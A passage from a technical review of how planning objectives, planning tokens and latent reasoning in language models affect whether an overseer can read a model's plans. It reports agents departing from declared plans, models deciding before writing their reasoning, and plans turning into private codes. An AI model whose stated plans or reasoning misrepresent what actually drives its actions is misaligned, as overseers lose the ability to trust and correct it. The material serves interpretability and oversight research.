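This model solved all three path-star graphs in the study: two arms of five nodes, five arms of five nodes and two arms of twenty. When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward encoder or the previous-token head, its accuracy fell back to chance. They prove that once a next-token model has fully learned the shortcut, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, or deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Getting one bit wrong reverses the answer, so the training signal is again all-or-nothing. Predicting the previous token for every possible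 ending gives the model other ways to learn.

However, the original version of the method trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and a revised version was still about four times slower. In a later comparison with a fixed training set and more node names, the method also began to fail on graphs with seven arms of seven nodes.

Hu and colleagues prove that an ideal model of this kind forms belief states. They show that, as a consequence, the previous-token head can generate the text backward from the forward encoder's state, starting with the last token. In principle, a person inspecting the model could stop it after "She flew to" and read a possible ending before the model writes anything else. That ending would be only one sample, and the model might reach a different one when writing forward.

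A developer could turn the forecast into a plan by giving the sampled ending to the backward encoder and having the model write toward it. The goal would then be in plain words and feed into every prediction. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this with short children's stories, supplying the endings themselves instead of sampling them. GPT-4 preferred this model's stories 64% of the time over those of a standard transformer trained to fill in missing text.

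Next-latent prediction also aims for belief states but doesn't need a backward encoder. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues train a small network to predict the model's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. From the state at "to" and the word "New", it has to predict the state at "New". (LightMTP predicts states further ahead, without seeing the words in between.) For one step, the loss is

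$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda_h\, D(h_{t+1}, \hat h_{t+1}) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid \hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the real state $h_{t+1}$ and the predicted state $\hat h_{t+1}$. The last term trains the predicted state to produce the same next-token probabilities as the real one.

If next-token and next-state prediction were both perfect, every hidden state would be a belief state. The output head could produce a token from the current state, the small network could use that token to produce the next state, and the two could repeat these steps to the end of the text. This chain is easy to read because it consists of ordinary tokens. It also avoids averaging different futures, since the network receives each token before it predicts the next state.

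In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on two steps, drafts made this way averaged 4.6 accepted tokens beyond the next one on Wikipedia text and 2.8 on code. Separate heads trained on the same number of steps averaged 1.7 and 1.9. As with separate heads, the main gain is speed. The models' average benchmark accuracy rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, but their perplexity on the training distribution worsened from 10.52 to 10.88.

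In separate experiments on children's stories, linear probes on the next-latent models' hidden states predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better than probes on models trained with next-token prediction or separate heads.

A true belief state would be convenient to inspect, since everything relevant to the future would be in one vector instead of scattered over many positions. But next-latent training acts on the last layer, which later positions can't access, so the model could keep a complete summary there and still generate text from information in the lower layers.

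### What readable targets cost

Mahajan and colleagues tested both readable and unreadable targets. At 8 billion parameters, the learned summary averages 60.1% over the six tests, compared with 58.4% for the 12-token word set, 57.4% for next-token training and 55.6% for the 100-token word set. So the short word set does no worse than ordinary training. The long one, which would be more useful to an overseer, scores about ten points lower than the learned summary on each ARC test, but slightly higher on GSM8K. At 3 billion parameters, the learned summary and both word sets average within a point of one another.

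These figures probably overstate how much readability lowers performance, because the learned summary used about twice as much compute. They also depend on the choice of tests, and the ARC results account for most of the loss from the longer window.

Yin and colleagues found a much larger gap on some path-star graphs. They trained planning tokens to predict either the set of nodes in the answer or the autoencoder's code. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved.

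| Graph | GPT-2 large: word set | Code | GPT-2 small: word set | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 30 nodes | 87.9 | 99.2 | 82.7 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 20 nodes | 85.3 | 99.6 | 10.3 | 98.0 |
| 20 arms of 10 nodes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 99.9 |

The word set did badly mainly on larger graphs and in the smaller model. On two of the graphs, it also took more than four times as many training steps as the learned code. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the word set's lack of order, but token order prediction has not been tested against a learned code in the same way. Token order prediction's good results against next-token training suggest that a readable target doesn't have to hurt performance.

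A developer who only wanted a forecast could avoid losing performance by adding a word-set head to a finished model and training only that head. The head would then be a probe, with a probe's usual weaknesses. Changing the trunk's training is worth a loss in performance only if it makes the model's actual plan easier to read, and the benchmark scores don't measure whether it does.

### Whether anyone has used the heads to inspect a model

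Researchers have mostly treated these prediction heads as training aids. Mahajan and colleagues discarded theirs before testing. The only internals they examined were the reverse model's attention patterns on the family task, where three attention heads each attended mostly to one family at a time. This gives some idea of what the target contains, but not of what the forward model predicts. They leave probing and activation patching to future work.

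Zuhri and colleagues read forecasts from a trained head to speed up generation rather than for oversight. They sorted the words by score, used the list as a draft and checked it against the next-token head's predictions. At 7 billion parameters, the model accepted 1.4 to 1.6 tokens per pass, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for separate heads and about 3 for DeepSeek's design. The ranking did worse partly because it lists each word only once, so it can't draft a phrase that repeats a word. A person who read the ranking as a sentence would usually be wrong after a word or two.

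Yin and colleagues found that in layer 28 of GPT-2 large, the planning tokens attended to the correct arm of the graph, and the answer tokens attended to the planning tokens. Researchers therefore know to look for a plan at the planning tokens. They could test whether one is there by patching activations at those tokens between two problems with different goals.

Probes on the Belief State Transformer recovered every node of the answer from the hidden state before the first node, while probes on a next-token model recovered only some. During training, the last nodes became readable before the earlier ones, the same order in which teacherless models learn to predict them. But the probes might have computed part of the path themselves, because Hu and colleagues used small nonlinear probes and found that the hidden state also contained more of the graph. The model's previous-token head could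 have provided another check, since it can write out the path backward.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the structure of the hidden states their method produces. Researchers who try to decode longer stretches of future text have worked with ordinary models. *ParaScopes* (2025), for example, studies what existing transformers encode about upcoming text and distinguishes this from methods such as Semformer that change the training. No experiment on these new targets tested whether editing a forecast, or the hidden state behind it, changes the rest of the text.

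## Training models to write goals and planning tokens

Developers can also train a model to write its plan into the text. Many of these methods keep the next-token loss and change only the training text.

### A planning token before each reasoning step

In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) inserted planning tokens into worked solutions to mathematics problems. In one problem, Chenny is 10, Alyana is four years younger than Chenny, and Anne is two years older than Alyana. The solution has two steps, 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8, with a planning token before each.

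The simplest method chooses the token by the step's arithmetic operation, so a minus token goes before the first step and a plus token before the second. This works only when the steps are basic arithmetic. For a more general method, the researchers had a language model read the whole solved example and averaged its last-layer hidden states over each step to get one vector per step. The K-means clustering algorithm then sorted these vectors into groups, usually five, and each step's group number became its token. In a third version, an autoencoder learned to reconstruct each vector from a mixture of a few learned vectors, and the token was the index of the learned vector with the most weight.

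Wang and colleagues then added the tokens to the model's vocabulary and fine-tuned it to maximise

$$\log p(t_1, r_1, \dots, t_S, r_S, t_{\text{answer}}, y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $r_i$ is a reasoning step, $t_i$ is its planning token, and $y$ is the answer, which always has the same token before it. This is the ordinary next-token loss on a slightly longer text. Given a new problem, the model has to choose a planning token before it writes each step.

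The table shows the percentage of problems that two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, solved after fine-tuning. As a control, the researchers put the same tokens before every step, which gives the model extra positions to compute in but no information about the step.

| Token before each step | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | MATH, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 44.6 | 7.2 |
| Same tokens every time | 38.5 | 47.9 | 7.9 |
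| Arithmetic operation | 39.5 | 41.9 | 4.6 |
| K-means group | 39.1 | 49.6 | 8.4 |
| Learned code | 40.0 | 50.6 | 8.5 |

On GSM8K, the learned code raised the larger model's score by 6 points, while the control raised it by 3.3. The smaller model's gain depends on the set-up. With six tokens before each step, it scored 38.8% using the learned code, barely more than with the control.

### Which planning tokens have a meaning

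Only the arithmetic tokens have a meaning a person can state in advance, and the 13-billion-parameter model performed worse with them than with no planning tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the less interpretable tokens performed better and leave interpretability to later work.

The smaller model also paid more attention to the tokens that people can't read. On average, its K-means tokens received almost twice as much attention as ordinary tokens, while its arithmetic tokens received less than a third as much. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but this difference suggests the model relied less on the readable plan.

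A person could try to name a learned code by reading the steps that follow it. Simple classifiers could predict the code from the text of a step, so the codes reflect something about the wording. But a choice among five codes carries at most 2.3 bits, which is enough to indicate the kind of step but not its conclusion.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether swapping one planning token for another changed the next step. The arithmetic tokens would suit such a test, because a researcher could replace a minus token with a plus token and check whether the model added instead of subtracting.

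### Copying a later fragment to an earlier point

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, made goals out of the training text itself. Their method, TRELAWNEY, copies a fragment from later in a text to an earlier point and puts it between two special markers. Take the path-star graph with arms 3-7-2-9-4 and 3-6-0-8-1 and the goal 1. The usual target is 3, 6, 0, 8, 1. With TRELAWNEY, it could become

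3, OPEN, 0, 8, CLOSE, 6, 0, 8, 1

where OPEN and CLOSE stand for the markers. In the training data, the stated fragment always turns up later in the path. Ordinary next-token training on such examples therefore teaches the model to state a goal and then reach it.

The copied fragment also makes the search easier to learn. Once the model has written 0, it can find 6 with a single backward lookup. Some examples copy only 8, which is one step from the goal, so the model practices shorter versions of the search, as in Frydenlund's modified tasks. Thankaraj and colleagues never copy 6, because the model would then have to make the hard choice inside the markers instead.

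Half of the training examples stay unchanged. The loss skips the OPEN marker, so the model doesn't learn when to state a goal, and the program running the model has to insert the marker. An overseer could therefore request a goal at any point. But the goal would then become part of the context, which might change what the model writes next.

### Goals from the model and goals from a user

On path-star graphs with two, five or twenty arms of five nodes, Llama 3.2 1B did no better than guessing after next-token training. After TRELAWNEY training, which taught it to write plans, it solved every problem without needing to write a goal. The plan was therefore probably in its hidden states on these graphs, and if the model did write a goal, the goal might only repeat a choice those states already contained.

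The two cases differ on harder problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two tasks. The first uses a path-star graph with two arms of ten nodes. The second asks for the strongly connected components of a graph, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. In the second task, the text lists the state of an algorithm after each step, and the copied fragment is a later state. "Fixed" fragments come from a set place in the path or from the first change in the algorithm's state. "Random" fragments can come from any later point, except the nodes the researchers excluded.

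| Fragments in training | Goal at test time | Path-star | Components, 11 nodes | Components, 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 | 62 | 27 |
| Fixed | None | 52 | 73 | 31 |
| Fixed | Written by the model | 57 | 73 | 34 |
| Fixed | Correct goal supplied | 100 | 84 | 47 |
| Random | None | 50 | 72 | 48 |
| Random | Written by the model | 91 | 78 | 51 |
| Random | Correct goal supplied | 91 | 83 | 54 |

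The path-star results are good evidence that a written goal can control what the model writes next. With fixed fragments, the model solved 57% of problems when it wrote its own goal and 100% when a user supplied the right one. Only the text between the markers changed, so it must have affected which arm the model chose. The model usually couldn't find the right goal itself, even though it could follow one. With random fragments, the model guessed when it wrote no goal and solved 91% of problems when it wrote one, so it apparently needed the written goal.

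On the components task, most of the improvement came without a written goal. For graphs of 15 nodes, random fragments raised accuracy from 27% to 48%, and writing a goal added only three points. Many of those goals may have contained little information, because the state often stays the same for most of the text. In the published example, the goal is identical to the current state.

Larger models may also not need to write a goal. After TRELAWNEY training, Llama 3.2 3B solved the ten-node graphs without writing one. This removes the best reason to believe that the model makes its decision in the written goal.

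Supplying a goal shows whether a user can control the model, but only a goal that the model writes itself could reveal its intentions. Thankaraj and colleagues supplied only correct goals. A stricter test would supply a goal from the wrong arm, such as 2, 9 in the example above. If the model then wrote 7, it would be following the supplied goal, whereas if it still wrote 6, it would be ignoring that goal and choosing from the prompt.

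### Reaching a sentence in a story

For children's stories, the text between the markers was a request such as "I want the 4th sentence from here to be", followed by the sentence. GPT-4 compared TRELAWNEY's stories with those from a next-token model given eight examples of the format in its prompt. It judged TRELAWNEY better at reaching the goal in 77% of comparisons and the next-token model better in 17%. In comparisons without goals, GPT-4 slightly preferred the next-token model, by 45% to 40%. The goal-reaching scores cover only sentences supplied to the model, so they don't show whether it would keep to an ending it wrote itself.

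A story can also contain the requested sentence without building toward it. In one published comparison, the requested fourth sentence was "The goat looked for another way inside but there was none." The winning story has it in the right place, but the three sentences before it are about a thirsty goat and a tall tree, with nothing for the goat to get inside. GPT-4 described the narrative as coherent. The goal clearly determined the fourth sentence, but it seems to have had little effect on the earlier ones. It would have to shape those sentences to count as a plan.

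### Training longer plans

Later methods train models to write plans in full sentences. In *Learning to Plan Before Answering*, Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write a general plan for each problem and then a solution. If the solution was wrong, the model revised the plan and tried again. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the plans that led to correct answers. It solved 30.2% of MATH problems, compared with 28.2% for a similar method without plans. When they added blank tokens to the method without plans to make its responses about as long, it solved 28.3%, so the extra length doesn't explain the gain.

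Their instructions forbid details of the specific problem, which keeps the answer out of the plan but also limits what an overseer can learn from it. One successful plan was to simplify each square root separately, consider the signs and combine like terms. Very different solutions could follow that plan. Zhang and colleagues also warn that solutions may not match their plans.

*PLAN-TUNING* (2025) includes a version that trains one model only to write plans and uses a second model, with no extra training, to carry them out. This separation helps with inspection because the second model has no access to the planner's hidden states, so anything the planner contributes has to pass through the text. However, the second model might still ignore the plan.

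Reinforcement learning can reward a plan for being useful. *RLP* (2025) does this during pretraining. Before predicting token $x_t$, the model writes a short thought $c_t$, and its reward is

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that gets no thought. If the thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69. A thought that the model ignores earns roughly nothing. This objective therefore rewards influence directly, although only on the next token.

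*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) extends the idea to whole chapters. A model writes a plan for the next chapter of a book and gets a reward if the plan makes the real chapter more likely. Expert judges strongly preferred the resulting stories to those from the baselines. But a plan such as "the chapter is interesting" might make almost any chapter slightly more likely. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) therefore adds a penalty when the plan also makes a random chapter from another book more likely. The penalty favors specific plans, which an overseer would also want. The reward still measures how well a plan predicts what a human author wrote, so a good score doesn't mean the model's own chapter will follow the plan.

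### When the model ignores its plan

Wyatt and colleagues call for evaluations of whether generated text follows its plan. The largest tests so far use agents, which are models that act through tools over several steps. These agents got their plans through prompting rather than a training objective, so the results are a baseline for new objectives.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then act one step at a time. They counted a run as faithful if the model carried out every checkable step in order, even if it also took other actions. The models were faithful in 12% to 45% of runs on household and software benchmarks and one of two web benchmarks, and in 42% to 68% on the other web benchmark. They were least faithful to long plans. On one benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B followed 62% of its shortest plans but only 4%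 of those with more than ten steps.

The measure is strict because a single skipped step makes a run unfaithful, and an agent may have good reasons to change course after seeing new information. Still, an overseer who approved a twelve-step plan would usually see the agent depart from it. Oota and colleagues found that using programs to enforce the plan's structure worked better than leaving the model to follow the plan. On the household tasks, the success rate rose from 48% to 92%.

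In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave four models a standard plan for fixing software bugs: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. In other runs, they removed the plan, changed it by cutting, adding or reordering steps, or repeated it every five actions. They recorded over 21,000 runs in total. Without a plan, the models fell back on workflows from their training and fixed fewer bugs. Repeating the plan reduced violations of the plan and improved results.

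Removing a step from the plan lowered performance even when the agent usually skipped that step, so the plan's text influenced the agent in some way other than by giving it steps to follow. A test that edits the plan therefore has to check that the output changes as the edit describes, because a change alone doesn't show that the plan's meaning governs the output.

Reasoning transplanted from another decision can strongly affect which action a model chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another, in 396 mismatched pairs. When made to choose, the model gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original action 0.13 to 0.17. The transplanted text may have described the other situation as well as a plan for it, so the model could have been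 responding to those facts rather than to the plan. The text also had less influence as the model's preference for an action grew stronger, so edits made late in the reasoning may have less effect.

### When the decision comes before the plan

A written plan can match the output perfectly even if the model made its decision before writing the plan. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to use a tool. Linear probes could predict the decision from hidden states before the model had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5.

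They then steered the models toward or away from using a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered toward using the tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A person reading that reasoning would see an argument for the action, but not the steering that caused it.

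However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The probe may also have detected features of the request that usually lead to a tool call. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that in one reasoning model, probes predicted the final answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

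Training seems to affect when a model makes its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model that reasons before deciding whether to intervene with one that decides directly. In the direct model, a probe at the end of the prompt could read the decision almost perfectly. In the reasoning model, probes did little better than a prediction from the text alone until near the end of the reasoning, when their score rose to 0.976. Training a model to plan in writing could make the text part of how it decides. Researchers would have to check this for each model, for example by probing a TRELAWNEY-trained model for its choice of arm before it writes its goal.

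### When the plan becomes a private code

A planning token can control the next step and still be unreadable, which is probably true to some extent of Wang and colleagues' learned codes. Several successors go further, mostly to save computation. *Token Assorted* (2025) replaces the first part of the written reasoning with learned codes, turning 32 tokens of text into two codes in one example. *CIRF* (2026) converts the whole reasoning into a short series of codes and their results, followed by the answer. Unlike Semformer's planning vectors, these codes are discrete, so a person could at least count and compare them.

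*iCLP* (2025) compresses each plain-language plan into a few entries from a learned codebook and trains the model to write those entries before its reasoning. Developers could build a rough dictionary by collecting the written plans that share an entry. After fine-tuning, though, the model might use an entry differently, making the dictionary wrong. To test the dictionary, developers would have to swap entries and check that the reasoning changes as it predicts.

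Ordinary words can become a code too. *RLP* and the story methods reward plans that improve predictions, whether or not a person would understand them. For example, a model could learn that a stock phrase helps it predict violent scenes. Paraphrasing the plan would test for this, because a plan that works through its meaning should still work when reworded. Another safeguard is to have an untrained model carry out the plan, as in *PLAN-TUNING*, since that model has had no chance to learn the code.

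## Computing several steps ahead in unwritten vectors

A learned code is still a token, so a person can at least see when a model uses one. In latent reasoning, the model computes intermediate steps as hidden states, feeds them back to itself as input, and writes only the result, which leaves no text of those steps for a person to read. However, what the hidden states contain depends on what developers train them to predict, and some methods train them to predict words.

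### Coconut

Normally, a language model turns its last hidden state into a token and takes that token as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the token and uses the hidden state as the next input. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to generating tokens.

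Training starts from written solutions and removes their steps one at a time. In the problem about Anne's age, the steps are 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8. The model first learns to write both steps. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step, and the model writes only the second step and the answer. Then vectors replace the second step as well. The loss covers only the remaining text, so, as Hao and colleagues point out, it doesn't train a vector to compress the step it replaced. The first two vectors might encode 6, or anything else that helps the model reach 8.

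The researchers tested Coconut on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed to require search. A ProsQA problem lists made-up facts such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories someone called Alex belongs to. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-2 solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
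| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing instead of vectors | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's vectors, without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of Coconut's improvement comes from removing the written steps in stages. The vectors help more on GSM8K, but Coconut still does worse there than written reasoning.

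The researchers made the model start writing after one or two vectors to see what the vectors contained. In one problem, the most likely category after the first vector was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", a category on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. They concluded that the vectors hold several paths at once and that the model does a breadth-first search, exploring all the branches one level at a time.

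### Latent lookahead training

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple (2026) give every vector a target. Suppose the first row of a 4×4 Sudoku is blank, 2, blank, 4. The missing digits are 1 and 3, but the row alone doesn't determine their order. If the second blank's column already contains a 1, the second blank must be 3 and the first must be 1. A model that writes the row from left to right therefore has to work out the second blank before it can fill the first.

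With three lookahead steps, the model does the following:

1. It reads the puzzle. Its last hidden state at the final position becomes the first vector.
2. It feeds that vector back as input to compute the second, then does the same to compute the third, without choosing any digits.
3. It processes the puzzle and all three vectors once more. In this pass the vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so the third can influence the first.
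4. The output head turns the updated first vector into the next token, 1.

The row should read 1, 2, 3, 4, so in training the targets for the three vectors are 1, 2 and 3. If $S$ is the set of positions where the model looks ahead and $\tau$ is the number of vectors at each, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next}} - \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p(x_{i+j} \mid x_{\le i}, z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,\tau})$$

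where $z_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th vector after token $x_i$. The vectors stay in the context, so later tokens can attend to them too, unlike the output of heads used only in training.

Training takes a lot of computation because each vector depends on the one before. An ordinary training step runs the text through the model once, while latent lookahead needs $\tau + 1$ passes, or 71 for the 70 vectors used on 9×9 Sudoku. The computation would also grow with the number of lookahead positions if the model handled them one after another. Noci and colleagues avoid this by preventing vectors at different positions from attending to one another, so the model can compute the first vector at every position together, then the second at every position, and so on.

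### Results on puzzles and pretrained models

The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch and had them look ahead once, just before the answer, with enough vectors to cover the whole Sudoku solution or, for ProsQA, the whole reasoning chain. A control used the same number of empty pause tokens, and only the last one had a training target, which was the next token. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

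| Method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

The gain on 9×9 Sudoku is the most convincing, because pause tokens didn't help there. The maze result is weak, because the test set had only 200 mazes and latent lookahead solved about six more of them than next-token training did.

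Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. A 32-layer next-token model solved 80% of the 4×4 puzzles, while a two-layer model with 15 lookahead steps, which takes about as much computation, solved 89%. Removing the targets for the intermediate vectors also reduced the benefit. Multi-token heads stopped helping as they predicted more tokens, but latent lookahead kept improving.

The method did little for models already pretrained on ordinary text. On GSM8K, the gains shrank to at most one percentage point. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 38.0% to 39.0% with four vectors and to 37.9% with six. Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 46.3% to 47.0% with sixteen vectors and didn't improve on Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, which would fit the evidence of planning in ordinary models. They also note that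 pause tokens help more when models train with them from the start.

### Reading the lookahead vectors

The model's own output head turns each of these vectors into probabilities over tokens, so reading them requires no probe. On 4×4 Sudoku, the first vector's probabilities moved toward the correct digit as the model took more steps. By the end, most vectors clearly favoured one digit, usually the right one, and others were split between several. The researchers describe the split vectors as a superposition of possible states. But any next-token model divides its probability among several tokens when it is unsure, so the split may show only uncertainty.

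What a person reads from the vectors can also differ from what the model goes on to write. When the researchers took the whole solution directly from the vectors, accuracy was lower than when the model wrote it one token at a time, so the two solutions must have differed on some puzzles.

In ordinary text, the vectors could mix different continuations into a forecast such as "New Angeles", as separate heads can, because the model computes them without choosing any tokens. A Sudoku with a single solution doesn't have this problem.

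Some evidence suggests that the forecasts influence the output. Models trained so that later vectors couldn't influence earlier ones did worse, so forecasts of later cells probably help with the first digit. However, the researchers didn't change any vectors in a trained model. In the example row, one could replace the third cell's vector with one that predicts 1 and check whether the model then writes 3 in the first cell.

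Latent lookahead would make planning less visible to an overseer if developers used it to replace written reasoning. A vector can show that the third cell will be 3, but a written explanation could also include the fact that the column already contains a 1. The next-token Sudoku model wrote no reasoning, so adding readable vectors takes nothing away from the overseer.

### Feeding multi-token forecasts back

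Using the extra heads that some models already have would take less compute. *Can the Future Inform the Present?*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using multi-token forecasts during generation to refine the prediction of the next token. The refinement happens within a single forward pass, so it adds little compute to text generation.

This would let the forecasts affect the output, so an overseer could edit one and see whether the next token changes. But the paper calls its early results "inconclusive" and only suggests that the method might work better at scale. The model could also learn to ignore the forecasts.

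### Whether models need their latent vectors

Decoding a vector reveals little about a model's decision if the model would have made the same decision without it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains one model to reason both in writing and in vectors. CODI aligns the hidden states of the two modes at a key token, so its individual vectors still have no training targets of their own.

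On ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers cut latent reasoning short, even to no vectors at all. The researchers also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in vectors. On ProsQA, the Coconut versions were exactly as accurate when they answered immediately as when they used vectors. The advantage that Hao and colleagues attributed to searching in vectors therefore seems to come from training, though the model might still search while it reads the prompt.

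*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on GPT-2 with more controls. One control used Coconut's training stages but replaced the vectors with learned tokens that feed nothing back. Another kept the vectors but mixed other stages into each stage of training. The table shows accuracy with the vectors or tokens, then without them.

| Model | ProsQA | GSM8K |
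|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Learned tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |

Coconut clearly relies on its vectors for arithmetic. But removing them may also disrupt the model in other ways, since its 7.7% accuracy without them is well below the 16.5% Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly. The mixed-stage model did better without its vectors, perhaps because its training had continued to include written steps and it went back to writing them.

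Aswal and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces hidden states instead of removing them. They inserted hidden states from one problem into a run prompted with another and measured how far the output moved toward the first problem's answer. On ProsQA, inserting the vectors had almost no effect. On arithmetic, inserting all of them together strongly restored the first problem's answer in both Coconut and CODI.

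The researchers argue that influence is a matter of degree. On ProsQA, they changed some of Coconut's answers by amplifying the directions in its vectors that most affected the loss by up to 100 times, and random directions had less effect. Because the amplification was so large, the result mainly shows that the vectors can change an answer and gives little reason to think that they normally do.

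### Decoding arithmetic from the vectors

The models use their vectors for arithmetic, and in one problem the result of each step can be read from those vectors. Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed Coconut's vectors through the output head, the most likely tokens at three different vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

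To check this over many problems, the researchers searched the ten most likely tokens at each vector for a complete known solution. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, this search found one for 65% of the problems the model answered correctly, and for 93% when numbers in the question could also count as inputs to a step. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because they mostly encoded results rather than inputs. Searching for solutions to other problems succeeded at most 8% of the time, so the search wasn't just finding numbers by chance.

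When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In these cases, the vectors encoded a wrong solution more strongly. An overseer looking for the expected reasoning could find it and wrongly conclude that the model had followed it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that doesn't require knowing the solution. It generates a candidate step that could explain a decoded number, changes one of the step's inputs in the prompt, and checks whether the decoded number changes to match. For example, if the prompt is changed to say Carmen took 12 minutes per crossword, the 30 should become 36. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a full set of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rates were much lower for incorrect answers, and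 for Coconut on the larger Llama 3.2 1B.

These checks show that a vector follows the numbers in the prompt, but they don't show that the answer depends on it, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. Patching studies of CODI cited by Aswal and colleagues come closer to showing this dependence. When researchers replaced a vector that stored an intermediate result with an average vector from problems with the same result, accuracy held up. When the average came from problems with a different result, the answer sometimes changed to the one the new result implied. For these simple problems, at least part of the decoded content matches the computation.

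Longer calculations may not work this way. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied probes and patching to CODI on chains of calculations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that it found intermediate states only in tasks with fewer than three steps. Some vectors also have more influence than others, according to Aswal and colleagues' summary of *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), so a reader who weighted them all equally could misjudge which steps mattered.

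### Readable patterns without the proposed mechanism

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the patterns others had decoded were specific to latent reasoning. The supposed breadth-first search appeared just as clearly in the control with learned tokens, which feeds no vectors back, but reversed in the mixed-stage model, which does. The pattern therefore depends on the training stages, and Coconut shows it on a task where removing the vectors barely matters.

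On arithmetic problems, the learned-token control encoded correct intermediate results more often than CODI did, but it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. So a model can have more readable intermediate states and still use them less. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent vectors are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" and that researchers should test their influence before interpreting them. Their main experiments used GPT-2 with six latent steps, so they don't show how larger models behave.

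### Training each vector to match a written step

Developers can also make latent reasoning more readable by giving each vector a written step as its training target. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this to fix a failure in Coconut, whose accuracy fell to 12.5% in one test with five latent vectors. The vectors had become nearly identical and mostly encoded numbers, with almost no information about whether to add or subtract.

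Their method trains a second language model, the decoder, to write out each step from the corresponding vector alone. If $z_k$ is the vector and $s_k$ the written step, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \log p(s_k \mid z_k)$$

The gradient passes through the decoder into the main model, which learns to encode the step in the vector. The decoder never receives the problem, so in the example about Anne's age, the first vector would have to contain enough information for the decoder to write "10 − 4 = 6".

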